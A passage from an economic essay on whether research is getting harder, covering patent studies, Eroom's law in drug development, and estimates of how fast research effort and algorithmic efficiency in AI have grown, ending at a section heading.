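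One study matched American patents to confidential census records of all private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose over the period, as did breakthrough patents per dollar. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Among listed companies, ordinary patents per dollar fell, which might explain why earlier studies of those companies reached more pessimistic conclusions.

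Fort and colleagues also found that when a firm raised its research spending by 10% in the late 1970s, its patents rose by about 2.6%. By the mid-2010s, the same increase in spending came with about 4.8% more patents. These are correlations, so something else could have raised both spending and patents, but its influence would have had to strengthen over four decades to produce the trend.

Fort and colleagues found that growth in a firm's stock of patents was linked to growth in its sales per worker about as strongly at the end of the period as at the beginning, which they take as evidence that patents had not become less valuable. The growth that patents don't explain weakened, especially after 2002. Asterisk connects this to evidence that the most productive firms no longer gain market share as they once did. Decker and colleagues found that less productive firms had gained ground, and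 Akcigit and Ates traced most of the problem to lagging firms failing to catch up with leaders.

This is good evidence against the claim that inventors have run out of things to patent, but much weaker evidence against the claim that steady growth needs growing research effort. Fort and colleagues find a link between *percentage* growth in a firm's patents and percentage growth in its productivity. Suppose a firm holds 1,000 patents and its laboratory produces 100 a year. Its stock grows by 10% in the first year, but once it holds 2,000 patents, the same laboratory adds only 5%. To keep the stock growing by 10% a year, the firm must produce more patents each year, and unless patents per dollar rise just as fast, it must also spend more on research each year. Fort and colleagues do find that patents per dollar have risen, but Asterisk puts the increase at about 50% since 1977, which is only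 around 1% a year.

Patents also represent only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Several measures of scientific progress that Clancy collects look worse. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in the sciences went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years. The share is now closer to 50%. In samples of equal size, the number of distinct phrases in the titles of scientific papers grew for most of the twentieth century and has fallen since about 2005. Such measures also depend on citation habits and how committees award prizes, so none is decisive, but it is hard to conclude from them that discovery is as easy as ever.

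### What growth data cannot separate

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* makes a more general version of the complaint. It argues that three parameters could explain why rising research effort brings only steady growth: idea difficulty (β), duplication (λ), and the strength of the link from technology to output.

The algebra is short. Write σ (sigma) for the link, so that output is A^σ. A σ below 1 means that doubling the technology less than doubles output. In balanced growth, technology grows at (λ/β) · g_R, so output grows at

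(σ · λ / β) · g_R

If output grows a third as fast as effort, β could be 3, λ could be one third, or σ could be one third, with the other two parameters equal to 1 in each case. All three cases give the same growth figures.

How much this matters depends on the parameter. If σ is constant at one third, substituting output into the growth equation gives an equation of the original form, with β/σ = 3 in place of β. Output then slows exactly as fast as if ideas were three times harder to find, so the forecast doesn't change, though a government might choose a different remedy. Duplication does change the forecast, because with λ = 1/3 and β = 1, doubling times lengthen only a third as fast once effort stops growing.

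A link that weakens over time would be a bigger problem for Bloom and colleagues, because part of the fall in research productivity they measured would then come from markets getting worse since the 1970s. Their β would be too high, and growth could recover without any extra research. Fort and colleagues' findings for the years since 2002 fit this possibility. It applies mainly to firms and the whole economy, because a transistor count doesn't depend on whether the best firm wins market share.

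### Obsolete research and less able researchers

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) studied American manufacturers between 1976 and 2018 and found that an extra dollar of research raised a firm's output by more than it used to. But rivals' research had also become more effective, so each firm's innovations went out of date sooner.

Economists treat a firm's past research as a stock that grows with new spending and loses value with age. For example, a firm that spends $100 million a year can sustain a stock worth $1 billion if a tenth of it becomes obsolete each year, because the yearly loss equals the yearly spending. If a fifth becomes obsolete each year, the same spending sustains only $500 million. Faster obsolescence can therefore weaken a firm's productivity growth even if its researchers are doing better work than before.

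Obsolescence may explain much of the fall in research productivity in the firm data, but it is a weaker explanation for a whole technology. When one company's new chip makes a rival's obsolete, the rival loses sales, but the best available chip has still improved. Obsolescence within the industry doesn't slow the growth of transistor density, so it can't account for the 18-fold rise in the research effort behind that growth.

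A different explanation is that as a field expands, it may have to hire people with less talent for research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, used earnings data to estimate this effect and concluded that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. If a field doubles its staff while average ability falls by a quarter, effective effort rises only 1.5-fold. An economist who counts only staff will overestimate how much extra effort the field needed, and therefore β.

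Bloom and colleagues believe that measuring research effort in wages already accounts for the fall in average researcher ability. This correction works only as far as pay reflects research ability, and Ekerdt and Wu's estimates suggest that it misses much of the fall. Ekerdt and Wu still use a semi-endogenous growth model, in which lasting growth needs growing research effort, but they dispute how severe the permanent part of the decline in research productivity is. The fall in ability is temporary, because it stops once research no longer takes a rising share of the workforce.

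### The burden of knowledge

Research can also get harder because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, which Benjamin Jones called "the burden of knowledge" in 2009. Fishing-out makes the remaining ideas harder to find no matter who is looking, whereas under the burden of knowledge good ideas may still be plentiful at the frontier, but researchers take longer to reach it. Both would make research productivity fall as a technology advances, so both show up as a positive β.

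If the burden of knowledge is growing, inventors should be older when they first patent, specialise more narrowly, and work in larger teams to cover what one person no longer can. Benjamin Jones found that first patents came later and that teams had grown. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang (2026) report that teams now produce 80% of American patents, up from 45% in 1976. They model the change as a rise in the productivity of teams relative to people working alone, which could come from better ways of working together as well as from the burden of knowledge.

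Longer training alone explains little of the fall in research productivity. A researcher who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of her working life, while Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 41-fold across the American economy. If the burden of knowledge is a major cause, most of its effect must come from specialisation and the effort of coordinating specialists.

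Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for the same pattern in AI research. He analyzed 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences between 1983 and 2023, plus 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations each, mostly from the last decade of that period. The average number of co-authors and references per paper rose over time, and both rose faster among the preprints.

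This is weak evidence for a growing burden of knowledge, though Harrison considered it good evidence. A commenter pointed out that universities now expect graduate students to publish more papers, and that joining other people's projects is an easy way to do so. Norms about how many references a paper needs may also have changed. Harrison agreed that he had worded his conclusion too strongly and called the result a small addition to what economists had found in patents. Unlike similar studies of mathematics and economics, his didn't restrict the sample to first-time authors, so the increase could partly reflect a greater share of papers by established researchers with many contacts.

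### Which objections apply to AI

AI developers can measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so weak competition, slow adoption and regulation can't distort it as they distort national productivity. Obsolescence isn't a problem either, because a new training method may destroy the commercial value of a rival's model but doesn't reduce the efficiency of the best method available.

The market objection matters again when estimating how much AI research will speed up the economy. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, draws on his study with Fort to question whether a vast supply of AI researchers would be enough to raise economic growth. If markets are the bottleneck, many more good ideas might raise living standards only slowly, even while the AI systems themselves improve quickly.

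The objection to percentages is weak in AI because capability seems to respond to percentage gains in effective compute. The worry about entirely new technologies is harder to dismiss. Efficiency at a fixed level of performance measures how little compute developers need to reproduce an old result, so it may miss a new method that makes a different kind of task possible. Researchers could exhaust one line of improvement, such as neural network design, while another opens up.

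A decline in researchers' average ability may matter more in AI than in the economists' data. A laboratory that more than doubles its staff every year probably can't keep average ability as high as when it could choose a few dozen people from the whole field. Headcount would then overstate the growth in research effort, and estimates of β would be too high. Copies of an AI system don't have this problem because they are all equally able.

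The size of β also can't be taken from another field, because estimates range from 0.2 for transistors to about 7 for corn. Under constant research effort, the doubling time would lengthen each year by less than two months at the low end of that range and by about five years at the high end.

The cause of a positive β also matters if AI systems take over research. Harrison notes that an advanced system could read all the relevant literature at once and so avoid the burden of knowledge that slows people down. But if AI research is getting harder mainly because people have already found the easy improvements, AI systems would face the same difficulty as the people they replace.

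## Drug research: better tools and falling output per dollar

Between 1950 and 2010, drug companies' tools improved enormously, but the companies produced far fewer new drugs per dollar of research. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) measured this fall by dividing the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending. The ratio halved about every nine years. They named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards, because computer chips had improved so much while drug research had become less efficient.

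The 2012 paper put the total fall at about 80-fold. Scannell's OECD essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, rounds it to a hundredfold. Halving every nine years for 60 years gives about the same figure (2^(60/9) ≈ 102).

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the improvements in research tools over the same decades. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Determining a protein's three-dimensional structure came to take less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken 50 years earlier. From these figures alone, one would have expected drugs to become much cheaper to discover.

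### What the measure counts

The FDA kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year until about 2010, while spending per drug kept rising. Munos (2009) studied the companies behind the roughly 1,200 new drugs approved since 1950 and found that their output had stayed essentially constant despite their attempts to raise it.

In the growth equation, a constant number of discoveries from growing effort means that β is above 1. Suppose that effort rose 100-fold, that researchers didn't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and that the stock of available drugs grew five-fold. The five-fold figure is invented for illustration. Then

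β = 1 + ln 100 / ln 5 = 3.9

This is close to the 4.5 that Bloom and colleagues' data give for corn with crop protection, and far above the 0.2 for transistors.

The true value of β is probably lower. Eroom's law uses spending adjusted for inflation but not for the rise in scientists' real pay. If that pay quadrupled over the period, effort rose only 25-fold and β falls to 3. Approvals are also a crude measure of progress. Scannell points out that COVID vaccines let billions of people return to normal life, while most new drugs offer small benefits, yet each counts as one approval.

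The calculation also attributes the whole fall in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find, because it holds the constant θ fixed. If something else made research less productive, such as stricter regulation, then θ fell and β is lower than calculated. This matters for forecasts because a high β means that progress itself keeps making research harder, whereas rules lower productivity further only if they keep getting stricter.

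### Four causes of the decline

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues gave four main causes, the first of which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to be better than the Beatles' and the old records were nearly free, and drug companies are in roughly that position. When a patent expires, the drug's price often drops to about a tenth of its previous level, but the drug works as well as ever. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%.

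A new drug must therefore improve on a good, cheap one, and small improvements are expensive to prove. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. Scannell argues that this pushes companies away from work on well-treated diseases, even where new ideas are no harder to find, and toward diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed. The problem grows with the stock of good drugs, so it looks like a high β in the growth equation.

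The "cautious regulator" problem is that regulators demand more evidence of safety after each disaster, such as the birth defects caused by thalidomide, and rarely relax their demands later. Regulation is only one possible reason that trials have become far more expensive. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a 2026 article in a biotech investor's newsletter, The Century of Biology, cites a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, who said that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. Some of the old methods were cheap because doctors in the 1950s and 1960s experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today.

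Companies also tended to "throw money at" the problem, adding staff and projects without much evidence that they would help. Rising profits paid for this for decades. In the early 1960s, the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but research spending now exceeds profits. Several large companies merged, hoping to become more efficient, but output per dollar kept falling.

The fourth cause was overestimating what basic science and mass screening could do. Companies moved from testing substances on whole animals to testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein. This made each test much cheaper, but a molecule that binds tightly to a protein in a dish may still not help a patient.

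Scannell and Bosley object that the simpler explanation many people would offer, that researchers picked the low-hanging fruit first, is often circular, because the only evidence that what remains is harder to find is that research has become less efficient. In their own theory, the low-hanging fruit is specifically laboratory tests that predict well what a drug will do in people.

### Prediction and brute force

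Scannell and Bosley modeled how companies choose which drug candidates to develop. In their model, every candidate has a score on a laboratory test and a true value in patients. The correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity. At a correlation of 1, the test ranks candidates perfectly, and at 0 it is no better than choosing at random. The company keeps only the candidates with the highest test scores, so testing more candidates lets it be more selective.

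For example, suppose one candidate in 100 would really work. The table, calculated from their formula, gives the share of chosen candidates that work. To keep the best one in 10,000 instead of the best one in 1,000, the company must test ten times as many candidates for each one it chooses.

| Correlation between test and patients | Share that work, keeping the best 1 in 1,000 | Share that work, keeping the best 1 in 10,000 |
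|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

When a test's correlation is 0.4, ten times as much testing raises the success rate from 14% to 21%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 increases the success rate slightly more, with no extra testing. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern over much of the range they examined, and found that extra testing achieves almost nothing when the test is very poor. They suspect that most drug researchers would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in correlation as experimental noise but regard a ten-fold increase in testing speed as a breakthrough.

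Adding more tests doesn't fully make up for bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of candidates would work and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 need 33 candidates, and three with correlations of 0.6 need 70. The single good test also picks fewer candidates that don't work.

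This suggests how productivity could fall while tools improved. Animal tests for antibiotics and blood pressure drugs predicted results in people well, so companies used them to find excellent drugs. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little reason to use the tests again. They moved on to diseases for which the tests predicted poorly, and kept using those tests for decades because they had nothing better. The average quality of the tests in use therefore declined, which could cancel out enormous gains in speed.

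Scannell and Bosley present this as a hypothesis. No one can measure predictive validity precisely, since that would mean giving large numbers of rejected candidates to patients. The best support comes from AstraZeneca, which introduced stricter checks on its drug targets and choice of patients. According to deepphenotype, in *Sources & Evidence*, the share of its candidates that successfully completed the last phase of trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The improvement is large, but one company's before-and-after comparison can't rule out luck or other changes.

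The model also explains why faster discovery does little by itself. The Century of Biology cites a report for the US government that estimated that work before human trials makes up only 7% of a drug's out-of-pocket cost, and the three phases of clinical trials about 68%. If AI made the early work free but the candidates were no better, those costs would fall by 7%. Better candidates would save far more, because companies would run fewer trials of drugs that don't work.

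### The recovery after 2010

The decline in approvals per dollar stopped around 2010, as Ringel and colleagues (2020) reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law*. Scannell accepts this but describes the improvement as modest compared with the earlier fall. Yearly approvals have roughly doubled since then, to about 50. But each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies develop more drugs for rare diseases, so the number of approvals overstates the gain in health.

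Scannell attributes the recovery to genetics, which made some tests better at predicting results. If a disease comes from a fault in one gene, researchers can study that fault in the laboratory and then find the patients who have it. The Century of Biology reports that drugs whose mechanism has genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less. In *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, liangchang argues that researchers have already used most of the good genetic targets. If so, the recovery might not last.

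It isn't clear whether the recovery has lasted. The Century of Biology says Scannell recently showed that Eroom's law has continued steadily, which is hard to reconcile with his OECD essay. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest drug companies, puts the cost of a new drug at over $3.5 billion and finds that the industry still faces challenges despite recent stabilisation.

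Other recent figures suggest a slower decline. Deloitte's *Be brave, be bold* (2025) puts the average cost per drug for the 20 large companies the consultancy follows at $2.23 billion in 2024. BioWorld's *Report shows increased pharma innovation despite rising R and D costs* gives Deloitte's figure for 2023 as $2.12 billion. The cost therefore rose 5% before adjusting for inflation, whereas a cost that doubles every nine years rises 8% a year after adjusting for inflation. One year's change is weak evidence, but it looks more like stagnation than a return to the productivity of earlier decades.

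Financial returns have improved more. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom* estimates that the average return on drugs in late development reached 7.0% in 2025, up from 4.3% in 2023. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* calls the recent improvement "genuine, if fragile". A few companies with GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, account for much of it. The median company's return rose only from 3.8% in 2024 to 4.0% in 2025. The average rose mainly because Deloitte expects higher sales per drug, which doesn't mean drugs have become cheaper to discover.

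### Comparing drug research with AI research

Most authors who discuss Eroom's law and AI together ask whether AI can help discover drugs. Scannell expects only modest gains in the near term, because diseases that lack good laboratory tests also lack good data for training AI systems. He answers claims that AI will transform the industry by pointing out that drugs cost 100 times more to develop than in 1950, even though computers have become faster. The Century of Biology is more hopeful that AI will help small companies find better drugs. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* treats the 2012 paper as relevant to science as a whole. None of these authors applies the four causes to AI research itself, so the comparison here is an inference from their work, and they might disagree.

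AI research has been far more productive than drug research so far. If β were between 3 and 4 in AI, as in the illustrative calculation for drugs, and research effort tripled every year, growth in algorithmic efficiency would settle at only 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use a round figure of threefold a year. Eroom's law would be a good guide to the future of AI only if its causes became much stronger in AI than they have been.

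### Small experiments and full-scale results

AI developers also screen candidates by testing new training methods on small models and using the most promising ones in a large, expensive training run. The predictive validity of this screening is the correlation between the methods' benefits in small experiments and their benefits at full scale.

The correlation between small-scale and full-scale results is probably much higher in AI than in drug research, since a small language model resembles a large one more than a mouse resembles a person. Performance also tends to improve smoothly with computing power, so developers can often extrapolate from small runs. But some methods help only at large scale, and developers who tested them only in small experiments would wrongly reject them.

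If AI systems proposed ten times as many research ideas, the benefit would depend on how well developers could test them. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a ten-fold increase in candidates raises the success rate by half when the correlation between test results and eventual outcomes is 0.4, and hardly at all when it is 0.1. With a low correlation, a laboratory could have a huge number of automated researchers and still make slow progress, much as drug companies did with their large libraries of molecules. But automated researchers might also design better small experiments, which would raise the correlation.

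AI developers can also check more easily than drug companies whether their small-scale tests predict results at larger scales. A laboratory can train models with 20 different methods at several sizes and see when the ranking of the methods changes. It can't afford to do this at the largest size, so some uncertainty remains, but drug companies have no comparable way to move gradually from cells in a dish to a person.

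Running out of tasks with good tests may be a bigger problem for AI. Developers can train systems on programming and mathematics by checking answers automatically. As systems master these tasks, more of the remaining improvement has to come from work that is hard to judge, such as choosing a business strategy. Developers would then have weaker evidence of what works, as drug companies did when they moved from infections to Alzheimer's. This would slow gains in general usefulness more than gains in algorithmic efficiency, because developers can still measure how much compute they need to reach an old level of performance.

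### Competition from existing models

Good existing models do make new ones harder to sell. Few customers will pay more for a new model if last year's is good enough, and models that anyone can download for free resemble generic drugs. A developer may therefore need a large improvement to earn back its costs, and each further improvement at the frontier takes far more computing power than the last.

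AI developers can use an old model to write code, produce training data and check the outputs of its successor, whereas an old drug does little to help anyone discover a new one. A hypertension drug that works well also leaves little room for another. AI developers don't have to abandon a field when someone else succeeds in it, because customers who have a model that programs well still want one that can handle larger projects.

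Small gains are also cheaper to demonstrate in AI than in drug research. In both fields, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as much data. For a drug company, that might mean recruiting thousands more patients at up to $500,000 each. An AI developer can usually run more test questions, although very long tasks are expensive to create and grade.

### Safety requirements and undisciplined spending

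Safety testing and security add costs to each AI release, and these could rise as systems become more dangerous. An accident could lead to stricter rules, as thalidomide did for drugs. Eroom's law is based on the number of approved drugs, so every extra approval requirement lowers measured productivity. But AI developers can measure algorithmic efficiency before release, so rules about release affect it only if they take people or computing power away from research. Rules that restrict training or internal experiments would affect it more directly.

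Even a large one-time diversion of staff would have a limited effect. Suppose the share of a laboratory's research effort spent on safety and security requirements rises from 5% to 30%, and none of this work improves efficiency. The effort left for improving efficiency falls by 26%. If total effort triples every year, the laboratory makes up the loss in just over three months. Requirements would have to take up a growing share of effort for years to have an effect close to the one they may have had on drug research.

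Undisciplined spending is a more believable similarity between drug companies and AI laboratories, because laboratories that more than double their staff every year probably waste some money. As with duplicated research, this makes a slowdown in spending less worrying, because a laboratory with a flat budget could cut the waste and lose little progress. Drug companies could do the same, so part of the 80-fold fall in their output per dollar may reflect waste rather than discoveries becoming harder.

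### Fast feedback and reusable gains

Drug research and AI research differ most in the speed of feedback. Deloitte reports that drug companies now take more than 100 months to get from the first human trials to an application for approval, so a team that chose the wrong target may not find out for most of a decade. Many AI experiments take days or weeks. Even if each round of experiments took a month, a laboratory could complete 100 rounds in 100 months, and each round could build on the results of the one before.

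Full-scale training runs are slower and more expensive, so AI developers don't get this advantage at every stage. They would lose more of it if progress came to depend on how systems perform over months of real work, because those tests would take a long time. Faster AI systems could shorten the work, but not the wait for a customer's decision or a laboratory result.

AI developers can also reuse their gains more widely than drug developers can. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model can make the next round of experiments cheaper and may improve performance on many kinds of task, whereas a new blood pressure drug doesn't make an Alzheimer's trial cheaper. liangchang writes that more data improves an AI model, which attracts more users, who supply more data, while the first success in drug research usually uses up the best opportunity, because companies start with the target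 that has the strongest evidence.

The contrast is overstated, because AI researchers also took easy opportunities first, such as removing duplicated text from their training data. Reusable gains can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ones, but whether they offset all of it depends on the return to research.

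## How fast research effort in AI has been growing

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so any error in measuring effort carries over into the return. If efficiency triples every year, a growth rate of 1.10, the return is 1.3 when effort grows 2.3-fold a year and 0.9 when it grows 3.3-fold. Published measures of AI research give both growth rates for effort. The difference matters because AI systems doing all the research on fixed compute could speed up their own progress if the return is above 1.

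Counting researchers is a reasonable first measure of effort in most sciences, but it would miss much of the research effort in AI, which relies more heavily on capital. American universities spent about 6% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software in 2020, and even physics departments spent only 15%. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from 151 computer vision models that deep learning research is roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research in general. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing power now makes up most of AI companies' expenses.

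### Staff

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, in line with the 2.3- to 2.4-fold that Tadepalli uses. These figures count all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If a company grew from 1,000 people to 5,300 in two years while the share doing research fell from 50% to 30%, its total staff would have grown 2.3-fold a year but its research staff only 1.8-fold.

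The number of research and engineering staff grows much more slowly across the whole AI sector than at the leading laboratories. Tadepalli puts the sector's growth at about 23% a year. The laboratories have probably expanded partly by hiring people who already worked on AI elsewhere, which adds less to the world's research effort than to their own.

The right figure depends on whose research produces the improvements. If the leading laboratories make nearly all the important discoveries, it is the growth of their own research effort. If they rely heavily on what universities and smaller companies publish, the sector's slower growth deserves some weight, and the return to research is higher than the laboratories' growth alone would suggest. Dividing a yearly tripling of efficiency by 23% growth in staff would give a return of about 5, as high as the one for transistors. But that calculation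 leaves out computing power, which has grown much faster than staff.

### Computing power for experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% paid for experiments at different scales, basic research, generating synthetic training data and similar work, so counting only final training runs would miss most of the research effort.

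The estimate covers one company in one year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. Not all of the 90% is strictly experimental, because generating training data for a model about to go on sale is closer to production than to research.

We also can't infer how fast experimental compute is growing from a 90% share in one year, and there is no good public series for it. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the growth of the world's AI chip capacity, about 3.3-fold a year, which they round down to threefold. That figure would be too low if the leading laboratories were taking a growing share of the world's chips.

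The laboratories' own spending has grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That sum includes the cost of serving customers, so it is only a rough guide to research spending.

### Adding the inputs together

Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth rate by its share of spending, which assumes that laboratories spend their money well. A laboratory that got more progress from its last dollar of chips than from its last dollar of salaries would buy more chips until both dollars brought the same progress. At that point, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which total effort grows when that input grows by 1%. If staff take a third of the budget, 3% more staff means 1% more effort. If laboratories misjudge what helps,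 the shares reflect only what they believe helps.

Tadepalli reports a calculation of this kind by Ho and Whitfill.

| Input | Share of research spending | Growth per year | Growth rate | Contribution to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 33% | 2.3-fold | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Compute | 67% | 3.7-fold | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| Total effort | 100% | 3.2-fold | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Research effort therefore doubled about every seven months, while staff alone doubled about every ten. Tadepalli uses staff growth as his main estimate because his model is about research labour, and he treats 1.15 as the top of his range.

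Total effort might have grown even faster. Tadepalli describes the 3.7-fold figure as growth in *spending* on compute, and each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. If that description is right, the amount of compute grew 4.8-fold a year and total effort grew about 3.8-fold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, where compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't.

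The weights are also reliable only near the current mix of inputs. A laboratory that multiplied its chips by ten without hiring anyone might lack the staff to design experiments for them, and each extra chip would then add less to research effort than its price suggests. Attempts to measure how well staff and compute can replace each other have so far been inconclusive.

### Counting AI systems as researchers

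The use of AI systems in research is the fastest-growing input, and the one with the least data. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a new family of models, reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run AI systems that write and test code for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. Internal use of AI agents, measured in the text they process, rose about 22-fold over the same period. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6, daily AI output per active researcher was more than double its peak with the previous model.

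OpenAI cautions that these adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own. Coding inference's share of research compute must have started at 1% or less to grow 100-fold, since a share can't exceed 100%. OpenAI gave only the ratio, so the share could have gone from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.01% to 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that research effort must now be growing much faster than threefold a year. They still use threefold in their calculations for two reasons. The share of spending that goes to AI researchers is unknown and probably low. Their figure for efficiency growth also comes from a 2024 study, and comparing 2026 effort with pre-2024 progress would make the return to research look too low.

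But the 100-fold rise is weaker evidence of faster growth in effort than it seems. When a laboratory moves a chip from experiments to coding agents, it gains AI labour but loses an experiment. The spending-weighted index counts both at the price of the chip, so the move alone leaves total effort unchanged. Effort grows faster only if the laboratory buys more chips or its AI systems get more research done on each chip.

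More research per chip could become a large source of growth. Tadepalli compares it to population growth, because a fixed stock of chips can do the work of more and more researchers. The table below starts from Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.15 and assumes, for illustration, that AI systems triple the research they do per chip every year. Each row adds the share of spending multiplied by ln 3 to that rate.

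| Share of research spending on running AI researchers | Growth rate of effort | Growth in effort per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.15 | 3.2-fold |
| 1% | 1.16 | 3.2-fold |
| 10% | 1.26 | 3.5-fold |
| 30% | 1.48 | 4.4-fold |
| 50% | 1.70 | 5.5-fold |

Leaving out AI labour therefore barely changes the figures for 2022 to 2024, but it could change a forecast a great deal if laboratories come to spend a third or a half of their research budgets on AI labour.

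### Limits on hiring

Staff growing 2.3-fold a year would multiply about 64-fold in five years. The leading laboratories can outgrow the rest of the sector only while they employ a small part of it. Suppose they employ 5% of all AI researchers and engineers today, a figure invented for illustration. If their staff grew 2.3-fold a year and the sector grew 23% a year, they would employ everyone in the sector in just under five years. They could recruit from other fields, but those recruits would need training and might be less suited to the work.

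If a shortage of researchers cut staff growth to 23% a year while compute kept growing 3.7-fold a year, total research effort would still grow 2.6-fold a year. Growth would probably be slower than that, because scarce researchers would command higher pay and so take a larger share of spending.

### Limits on money, chips and power

Compute is therefore the more important limit, and its growth depends partly on money. If OpenAI's compute budget kept tripling each year from $50 billion in 2026, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of what the American economy now produces in a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, but that investors, not customers, pay for most of the spending. So budgets could keep growing as long as investors expect large profits, but could fall abruptly if investors stopped expecting them.

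Growth in AI chip sales has already slowed. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The 3.3-fold figure describes the total stock of chips, and growth in the stock will fall towards 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate. If the stock grew 3.3-fold in one year, it would grow 2.7-fold in the next and 2.6-fold in the year after, ignoring chips that wear out.

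The leading laboratories' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if they take a bigger share of it. According to the summaries in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, these laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI compute in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic might rapidly increase their share over the next few years. After that, continued scaling would require "an economic transformation". A group that went from 20% of the world's chips to 60% in three years would multiply its compute by an extra 1.44 each year, but it could not then triple its share again.

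Research also competes with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI estimated in the same month that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so a laboratory that uses chips for research gives up customer revenue, which also helps pay for next year's chips.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. According to Epoch AI, AI's power capacity in January 2026 was already comparable to the peak demand of New York State. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year for five years while the computing done per watt doubled every two years, AI would need about 17 times as much power. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, it would need about 70 times as much.

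Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The report puts cancellations over three years at $85 billion, or about $28 billion a year on average. That is a little over half of what OpenAI alone has committed to compute for 2026, so opposition has so far slowed growth without setting a firm limit on it.

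### AI labour in place of people

AI systems that could do research would remove the limit that hiring places on research effort, because a laboratory could run another copy as soon as it had a chip to run it on. AI labour grows with the number of chips and the amount of research done on each one. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and research per chip triples each year, AI labour grows 7.5-fold a year, far faster than any laboratory could hire.

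The table uses the same spending weights as before, one third for labour and two thirds for compute. The last row shows an extreme case in which AI systems do all the work staff used to do.

| Case | Growth in labour per year | Growth in compute per year | Growth in effort per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's figures | 2.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Hiring slows to the sector's rate | 1.23-fold | 3.7-fold | 2.6-fold |
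| Hiring and chips both slow | 1.23-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Chips slow, AI replaces staff | 7.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |

In the third case, the growth rate of effort falls by about 40%, which would eventually make the doubling time of efficiency about 1.7 times as long. In the fourth, AI labour more than makes up for the slower growth in both people and chips.

The fourth case depends on two strong assumptions. AI systems must be able to do every research task, since any they can't do would still have to wait for people. Research per chip must also keep tripling, although those gains come from the research that the AI systems are doing. Replacing staff with AI systems also doesn't relieve a shortage of chips, because the systems and their experiments both need chips.

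## How fast AI algorithms have been improving

The return to research also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and estimates of that rate vary even more than estimates of effort. Central estimates range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much AI models would have improved from extra computing power alone and attribute the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. The result depends on the tasks they choose, the size of the models, and the stages of training they count. The improvement attributed to algorithms also includes the benefit of better training data, so Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

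### From image recognition to language models

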